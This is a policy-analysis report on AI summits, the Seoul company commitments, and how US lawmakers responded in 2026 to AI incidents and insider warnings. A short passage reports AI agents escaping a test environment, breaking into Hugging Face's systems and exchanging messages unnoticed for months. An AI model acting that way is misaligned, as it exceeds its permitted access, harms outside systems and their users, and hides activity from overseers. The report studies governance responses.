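The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 had a much wider agenda than the first two summits. Its statement covers access to AI, jobs, energy use, market concentration and the needs of poorer countries. Nine countries launched a platform for "public interest AI", and participants welcomed an observatory to track AI's energy use. Only one of the statement's six numbered paragraphs is mainly about safety. In it, the signatories praised the first two summits, noted the companies' commitments, and promised further work on the integrity of information and on transparency. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul.

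France, as host, broadened the Paris summit's agenda beyond AI safety before the new American government could have influenced it. Vance dismissed AI safety in Paris, but the name "AI Action Summit" already appears in the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, almost six months before Trump's election. France had also planned five workstreams, which covered public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security".

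France's position on rules was mixed. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, had called for a €500 million fund for public interest AI and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. Those standards would have been stricter than anything governments agreed at Bletchley or Seoul, but the final statement doesn't include the proposal.

The American government did affect who signed. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries at the close, and Climate Action later counted 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable". That explanation seems more plausible for the Trump administration than for Britain, which had signed a text promoting inclusivity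 and sustainability in Seoul nine months earlier, though under a different government.

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 moved the agenda further towards development. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has seven pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. Under the pillar called "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safe" or "safety".

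| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 16–21 February 2026 |
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Governments behind the main text | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries and the EU |
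| "Safe" or "safety" in the body of that text | 15 times | 12 times | 6 times | Never |

When the New Delhi summit closed, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to IANS's *88 countries, international organisations endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The embassy's list has 89 names, including a UN agricultural fund, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) gives a total of 91. This time the United States, Britain and China all signed. The text commits them to so little that they had little apparent reason to object.

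The countries attending probably influenced the agenda as much as the host did. Most of those at New Delhi have no company building frontier models, and getting access to AI is a more immediate problem for them than controlling it. Martin had predicted after Bletchley that governments such as Nigeria's and Brazil's would want a greater say, and the agenda changed when they got one.

### The United Nations as a rival venue

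The Paris signatories also supported two projects from the UN's Global Digital Compact: an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel overlaps with the international report that Bengio chairs, and the dialogue with the summits.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* reports that it brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, about twice as many countries as endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke there for about forty governments in the Freedom Online Coalition. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats.

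China has good reasons to prefer this kind of venue. In October 2023, as Britain was preparing for the Bletchley summit, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative, which stresses the equality of all countries and treats states as the only parties to international cooperation on AI. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a related group on helping countries build AI capacity attracted about 100 states.

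Advocates worried about extreme risks face an awkward choice of venue. A UN agreement would have more legitimacy, and a treaty on loss of control is hard to imagine without one. But a sympathetic summit host can put that subject at the top of the programme, as Sunak did, and can include the companies in the talks. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo written before the Paris meeting, warned that parallel efforts could draw political attention away from the summits and cause their focus to drift. Switzerland seems to want to link the summits with the UN's work, and has scheduled its own summit back to back with AI for Good, an annual event of the UN's telecommunications agency (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026).

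### What the summits caused

Politicians save announcements for summits, so an announcement made at one is weak evidence that the summit caused what was announced. It helps to ask what existed before the summit and whether governments could have done the same thing separately.

The memo on the summit series counts the national AI safety institutes among its early achievements. This is generous in the British case, because the institute was an existing taskforce under a new name. The Americans announced theirs in the same week as the Bletchley summit, and the deadline may have hurried them. The network of institutes is a better example, because no government could have formed it alone. Leaders agreed to form it at the Seoul summit. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) cites the American government's later announcement of the network's first meeting, in San Francisco.

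Companies gave access to their models more slowly than the speeches at Bletchley suggested they would. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024, almost six months after the summit. Politico reported that four major developers had agreed to let the British institute test their models before release, but three had not yet done so.

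The scientific report probably owes the most to Bletchley, where the countries attending agreed to support it, and it has continued after most governments lost enthusiasm. Ministers at Seoul looked forward to the next edition, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still came out, in the same month as the New Delhi summit.

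The governments' thresholds are the clearest failure. The ministers had a deadline and a fairly precise task, and the next summit's statement contains no sign that they completed it.

### Who kept the Seoul commitments

The companies' promise is easier to check, because each company either published a framework or didn't. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies joined after Seoul, as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the final number as twenty.

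Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, three months after the deadline, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The total does not seem to have grown much after that. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still found eight of the twenty signatories without one, so the rate of compliance was

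12 ÷ 20 = 60%.

The eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). However, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese developers had made a similar set of voluntary commitments in China.

The Seoul summit didn't prompt all twelve frameworks either. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had. The summit could therefore have prompted at most nine, and some of those nine companies might have written one anyway, since the leading developers had made such documents normal. Still, the Seoul commitments gave companies such as Amazon and Naver, a South Korean firm, a public deadline they would not otherwise have had.

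Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in a field without the decades of practice that aviation and nuclear power have had. Their more serious criticism is that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* also finds it often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. It names two, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, that have promised to commission outside reviews.

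### Talk, or lasting bodies

Critics of the summits can point out that the commitments in the texts became weaker as the number of signatories grew. Participants at Bletchley discussed requiring developers to prove that their models were safe, but by New Delhi governments were "taking note" of voluntary playbooks. No summit has produced a binding rule. Two-fifths of the companies missed a deadline they had publicly accepted, and they faced no consequence beyond being mentioned in some research papers.

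Martin's answer is that the unfortunate word "summit" made people expect leaders arguing until four in the morning over a binding text, when Bletchley was closer to a conference. He compared it with having no meeting at all, which he believed was the real alternative. He argued that the builders of the early internet never held such a discussion about security, and that everyone has suffered for it since. He thought the main result was a group of officials, scientists and executives who knew one another and would meet again. Gill was also fairly positive in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*. He wrote that two weeks earlier the package from Bletchley would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible, although he doubted that Britain would keep its influence for long.

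A summit seems able to start lasting work if a government has already agreed to run it afterwards. The scientific report lasted with support from Britain's science department, and the institutes lasted with budgets of their own. The companies' frameworks had named authors and a deadline, but nobody had the power to check them, and a little over half appeared. The thresholds had a deadline, but no person or office was responsible for drafting them. Without a government's prior agreement, the text depends on the next host, who may have other interests.

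### What Geneva could show

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. The Swiss government expects to spend about 6 million francs on it and has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to prepare it. Its two priorities are prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, so safety is at least back in the official description.

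The details are still open. In October 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said his government was "refining the thematic focus" and wanted continuity with New Delhi (The Tribune, *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Advocates therefore have some months to influence the programme before diplomats start circulating a text. They could follow Jess Whittlestone's advice in Transformer and offer proposals that reduce AI risks and also serve a government's other aims, such as preparing for AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, provided the second benefit is real.

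To save money, the Swiss will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government at the 2027 Geneva summit, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. This makes the summit a useful test of Martin's point about deadlines. If ministries and companies still publish many new commitments that June, the date alone is probably enough to produce them. If they publish few, the commitments at earlier summits may have depended on presidents and prime ministers wanting something to announce.

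The eight missing company frameworks could also help test whether summits cause companies to act. Hardly any seem to have appeared between May and November 2025, when no summit was near. If the Swiss asked for them by name and several appeared in the spring of 2027, that would be good evidence that a summit can prompt companies to publish, as well as give them an occasion to do so. A new domestic law could also prompt publication, so researchers would need to check whether companies not subject to such a law published too.

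It would also matter whether governments resumed work on the Seoul thresholds and assigned it to a particular office. The Swiss government says it wants partnerships and roadmaps that last. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Switzerland's, in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). By then it should be possible to see which of these partnerships and roadmaps still have staff and a budget.

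## What accidents and insiders' warnings do to the agenda

Between April 2026 and the midterm election on 3 November, American AI companies disclosed several alarming incidents, and some of the people building the technology gave unusually blunt warnings. Members of Congress already had bills on the subject, while the President opposed new rules. These seven months are therefore a good test of how accidents and warnings can affect an agenda.

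### April to September

In April Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told Mother Jones that a safety bill's prospects had improved over the summer as policy-makers learned about the risks of such models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in June that some federal officials had spent a year "singing a lullaby about the risks of frontier AI" before the administration began to take those risks seriously.

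In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that hundreds of agents took part. Anthropic reported a similar scare. OpenAI later revealed that its agents had been exchanging messages unnoticed for months.

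Also in July, senior people at several companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories said that society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, but that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

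On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". The posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system under control. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years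 at more than 10%, though he considered current models fairly low-risk.

Four days later Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they agreed.

### How the events compare with Birkland's definition

The table compares these events with the five parts of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Some of the judgments are debatable.

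| Event | Sudden | Rare | Harm, or a sign of greater harm | Definable community | Officials and public learn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's abilities | Partly | Yes | Sign of harm | No | No, the company knew first |
| Agents entering outside systems | Yes | At first | Both | Yes, Hugging Face and its users | Partly, as companies disclosed the details in stages |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | No | No | Opinion only | No | Yes |
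| Coxon's resignation | Yes | No | Testimony only | No | Yes |
| Amodei's essay | No | Fairly | Opinion only | No | Yes |

Only the agents' intrusions come close to meeting the definition. The statement and the essay, and probably the resignation, also fall short because they were planned. Coxon chose the day, and the story broke in an interview he gave to the *Wall Street Journal*.

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Whether he coordinated with them matters for judging his motives but makes little difference to classifying the resignation, because a resignation announced through the press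 is planned publicity either way. Kingdon's looser definition does cover it, as a powerful symbol that catches on.

So the event that fits the definition worst on harm and community drew a bigger response from Congress than the one that fits best.

### Why a resignation moved more lawmakers

The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters report, describes a broader reaction than earlier warnings from company staff had drawn. Politicians who don't often engage forcefully with AI joined in, including Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the committee that funds federal agencies, and two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

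The reaction in Congress is easy to exaggerate. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that "dozens" of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Even sixty would be only 11% of Congress's 535 members, and posting on X takes a politician almost no effort. One senior House Democrat said anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

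The earlier disclosures also had an effect, but apparently on different people. In early August, a month before Coxon resigned, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary pre-release security review of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading AI companies that week to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Security officials can work out what a technical disclosure implies, but few legislators have staff who can. To most people, agents escaping from a test environment probably sounded like a problem for one company's security team, whereas anyone can understand a researcher who says his colleagues fear that their work could kill everybody.

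Coxon was also credible for the same reason Hinton was in 2023. He gave up his equity in Anthropic, so it was hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, and colleagues who still worked there backed him under their own names. His personal story probably mattered less, since stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did in Schiff and Schiff's experiment.

But other insiders had already given similar warnings and drawn far less response. A safety researcher left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry, saying that the world was in danger, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The obvious difference by September was the summer's incidents, which lawmakers kept mentioning. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that "powerful AI models are breaking out of their labs". Senators Hawley and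 Blumenthal wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Coxon also cited the Hugging Face attack. In posts translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he called it a warning shot that had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a slower pace.

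The resignation therefore probably set off a reaction that the incidents had made more likely. This fits the research that DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues cite on repeated disasters. But nobody can say how widely Coxon's posts would have spread in a quieter month. OpenAI had just described its newest model as artificial general intelligence, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national safety requirements. Congress was about to return from its summer recess, with an election eight weeks away.

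### Many solutions for one warning

Coxon didn't endorse a bill, so legislators could use his warning to support whatever they already wanted. Within two days they had responded by calling for a kill switch, a ban on superintelligence, a new regulatory agency, a select committee, a special session and talks with China. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the posts "exhibit number 739" for passing his own bill. This was a fairly pure case of Cohen, March and Olsen's garbage can model, in which people attach solutions they already favor to new problems.

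WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describe the main proposals.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | First public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers must be able to shut advanced systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order it | 23 July 2026 |
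| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Independent audits, with power for the commerce secretary to restrict development in an "imminent catastrophic risk" | 23 July 2026 |
| Energy Department testing programme | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | The department would test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control | Before September 2026 |
| Senate safety bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Developers must take reasonable care to prevent harm | Earlier version in November 2023 |
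| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | A permanent ban on developing or deploying it | 3 September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | NIST would develop ways to find and control AI agents | 9 September 2026 |

Five of the six were public in some form before Coxon resigned. The sponsors of the sixth announced it the day after, but they cited the Hugging Face incident and can hardly have written it in a day. Work on the FRONTIER Act probably began before the Hugging Face breach became public, because the bill is long and detailed and came out in the same month as the disclosure.

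### Nineteen days in the Senate

The talks between Senate majority leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz looked the most promising. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that their draft would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing how the government could block the release of an unsafe model, a decision the company could challenge in federal court. Another provision would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

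On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee work would have to wait until after the election.

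On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets a bill pass quickly if nobody objects. The bill would have required an AI kill switch that companies would control themselves. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build one into software for analysing prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

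On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to an AI risk management bill. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), although he had called Coxon's posts "highly concerning" three weeks earlier. These attempts are little evidence of whether either bill had a majority, because one senator's objection was enough to block each.

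The next day Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, and proposed making companies liable for damage caused by recklessly designed agents, much as manufacturers are liable for faulty products. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that studies AI models, asked companies and the government to publish more about such incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on a next step. It shows one political advantage that incidents have over predictions, since a politician can act on an incident without taking a position on extinction.

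### What was missing

By mid-September the problem stream was well developed and the policy stream held many proposals, so the main obstacle was in the politics stream. On 14 September President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great power over the companies. Reuters took his remarks to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules. His opposition was not complete, since he had earlier said he favoured kill switches.

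Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that hasty regulation would lose the race with China. The House had only four working days left before the election, but lack of time can't fully explain its inaction, because Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September. By the next day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut".

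Amodei's essay may have made a law less likely. It gave Johnson an easy reply to executives who wanted a slower pace: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Hawley wanted regulation but objected that executives were also seeking an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules.

The policy stream also had gaps. Thune was the kind of elected leader Herweg and colleagues say a proposal needs, but he had no published text, and the negotiators disagreed about its strength. Preemption caused trouble, as it had for Walter Jones's oil-spill bill. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, so it lost support among safety advocates and some Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preempting state laws if the federal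 standard was too weak.

Still, politics seems to have been the bigger obstacle, since the finished bills got no further than the unfinished one. House leaders received the texts of two bipartisan bills in July, but Johnson signalled in September that he would act on neither before the recess.

### The White House accord

Trump did respond, without needing a vote in Congress. On 29 September, the day the Senate talks were reported to have stalled and Warner's bill failed, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, attended but didn't sign.

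The accord is one page long and has four layers:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it from outside.
- A committee of independent board members oversees the controls and receives the reports.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", but Blumenthal replied at Hawley's hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that companies have no common auditor or testing method. The signatories did promise to meet regularly to work out standards, which might eventually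 become law.

The wording seems to draw more on the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed than on Coxon's resignation. It requires companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, which closely matches those incidents. The dangers it lists are also closer to the incidents than to Coxon's fear of AI that improves itself. His resignation may still have helped bring about the meeting.

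Outside auditing was already a familiar proposal. The FRONTIER Act included it, and the leading companies had recommended outside inspections of their safety practices. In 2023, Sunak had similarly taken up a measure that specialists had ready and that needed no legislation.

### Do accidents do the work, or do prepared advocates?

The timing of events doesn't support the view that accidents and dramatic warnings achieved in 2026 what years of advocacy couldn't. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's letter with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same legislation, which "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills hadn't managed". But Thune and Klobuchar had introduced their bill in November 2023, and Thune told Reuters in July 2026 that the new version would address "catastrophic risks". At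 most, the letter helped to bring Cruz closer, and the three senators still couldn't agree on a text.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that crises make cooperation between the parties easier. Solender notes that after the Covid-19 pandemic and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Congress passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion semiconductor and research law and the first major gun safety law in decades, all with votes from both parties. But this list includes only successes, and the attack on the Capitol has no obvious connection to infrastructure or semiconductors.

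The other reading is that accidents help only people who have a bill ready. September's proposals fit this well, since nearly all of them predated the warning their sponsors used to promote them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, echoed Kingdon when he wrote on 9 September that "the AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." But the people with bills ready got publicity, and none of their bills became law. If preparation is what counts, Lieu and Trahan should have got further than legislators who had only an announcement.

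In their simplest form, both readings predict a law when an incident occurs and a bill is ready, and neither predicts one without an incident. They disagree only about what happens when an incident occurs and no bill is ready. The United States had both incidents and bills in 2026, so its case can't show which reading is right. The absence of a federal law before the election is evidence against both, unless they allow for a hostile president and Speaker.

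Bills also stalled after the previous wave of interest, in 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy, which they say kept the press and the public from learning enough about the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The debate of September 2026 was very public and still stalled, which makes secrecy a less convincing explanation.

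### Cases that could decide

The most useful cases would be incidents that occurred when nobody had drafted a bill. Britain may be one, because its ministers could see the same disclosures but were not planning a frontier AI bill that September. If Parliament passed one within a year or two and the drafts all dated from after the incidents, that would be evidence that accidents can produce laws without much preparation. Grumbles and Manley link the Bhopal disaster to an American law on emergency planning, so a researcher could also check whether anyone in Congress had a draft before the disaster. The sample would need to include disasters that produced no law too, such as the oil spills of the 1970s.

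To separate Coxon's influence from that of the incidents, researchers would need a list of everyone who has left an AI company with a public warning since 2023, including people who got little notice. For each departure, they could record the size of the audience, whether colleagues backed the warning, whether an incident had occurred in the three months before, and how many legislators responded within a week. If many legislators respond only when there has been a recent incident, a resignation is little more than a trigger. A large response without a recent incident would show that a credible insider can put the subject on the agenda alone. The departures may be too few and too varied to give a firm answer.

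The effect of political leaders is easier to study. The election gave Democrats control of the Senate from January 2027 but left Trump in office, so researchers could use a similar incident in 2027 to test how much the Senate majority matters. The states offer more cases, because all fifty received the same news in July and September 2026 but had different governors and different bills ready. Simply comparing states that had a bill ready with those that didn't would be misleading, since the former probably had more worried legislators to begin with. However, many state legislatures sit for only part of the year, on calendars unrelated to AI. Researchers could therefore compare states that had similar bills and sympathetic governors but differed in whether their legislatures were in session when the news broke.

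## Which risks gained attention and which lost it

The incidents and warnings of 2026 brought loss of control before Congress, which passed no law on it before the election. Meanwhile, state legislatures passed laws on deepfakes, chatbots and data centres, and in November voters in several states approved local limits on data centres. Critics of the extinction debate had predicted otherwise, warning since 2023, and in some cases earlier, that talk of extinction would push everyday harms off the agenda. To test that prediction, researchers would need to measure attention to each kind of risk over several years, and the available counts do that badly.

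### Counting attention

The simplest measure is how often legislators mention AI. *Policy and Governance*, a summary from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that mentions in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21.3% in 2024. The policy chapter of the next edition, *AI Index Report 2026*, has no newer figure, so the count stops well before the incidents of 2026. The count also doesn't distinguish a speech about extinction from one about AI in farming.

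Hearings are a little more informative. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. From 2017 to 2025, 113 witnesses testified on general AI governance, 74 on national security and defence, and 39 on finance and economic policy. The count also has categories for users' rights, the workforce and energy, but none for extreme risks. Testimony about loss of control presumably falls under general governance, along with many other topics. Companies supplied 37% of the witnesses in the Congress that began in 2025, up from 13% in the one that began in 2017, so campaigners of either kind can't account for all of the growth.

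Counts of state laws come closest to showing how much attention each risk received. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* (2025) found 144 new AI laws that year, of which 67 (47%) restricted deepfakes and only 28 imposed duties on private companies. Stanford HAI counted 150 state laws for the same year, but it included only laws containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it could miss a law on "automated decisions".

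The totals for 2026 also depend on who is counting. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports a New York University count of 109 AI laws and 28 data centre laws by 1 July, slightly behind the pace of 2025. *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026), a release from the campaign group Transparency Coalition, lists 84 AI laws for almost the same period. Both totals count a short amendment on deepfakes as one law, the same as Connecticut's new 74-page law on AI and online safety.

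The most detailed source is AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies described by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. Annotators read each document and decide which of 77 labels apply, and a second person checks their work. Another team used a language model to rate about 1,000 of these documents by the risks they cover. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Subdomain* lists the most-covered risks as security vulnerabilities, governance failures, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Environmental harm and the risks of many AI agents interacting were among the five least covered. The ratings use a March 2026 snapshot of the archive, taken before the Hugging Face break-in and the votes on data centres.

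These ratings are rough. Most of the documents are American federal proposals, many of which never became law, and the language model tended to rate a risk as covered wherever a text used governance vocabulary. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team chose the model after comparing five models with human reviewers on only six documents. AGORA also leaves out general laws that predate modern AI, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. This is reasonable for an archive of AI policy, but it means the ratings understate how much law already applies to discrimination.

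### The charge of distraction

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed for the 2022 study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* were already worried that stories about superintelligence distracted the public from pressing issues. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and likewise said they must not distract policy-makers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

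Critics argue that discrimination, working conditions and surveillance would have received more attention if extinction risk had received less. Their argument assumes that access to lawmakers is scarce, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian suggested when he said people feel they get one shot at Congress. For example, a senator whose only AI hearing in a year is about extinction will not have one about facial recognition that year.

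On the other side, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that one should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. Concern about one risk could raise concern about others. A legislator who hires an AI adviser because of extinction risk can also ask that adviser to review a bill on hiring software. A duty to report incidents can cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm as well as an agent that breaks into a network. Argument alone cannot settle the dispute, since distraction and reinforcement are both plausible and could occur together.

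### Three experiments with 10,800 people

The main evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

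The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about threats to humanity's existence, one about AI's present harms and one about its benefits, while the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

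The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings relative to the group that read nothing. The *p*-values are adjusted because, with 69 preregistered hypotheses, some results would look significant by chance.

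| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

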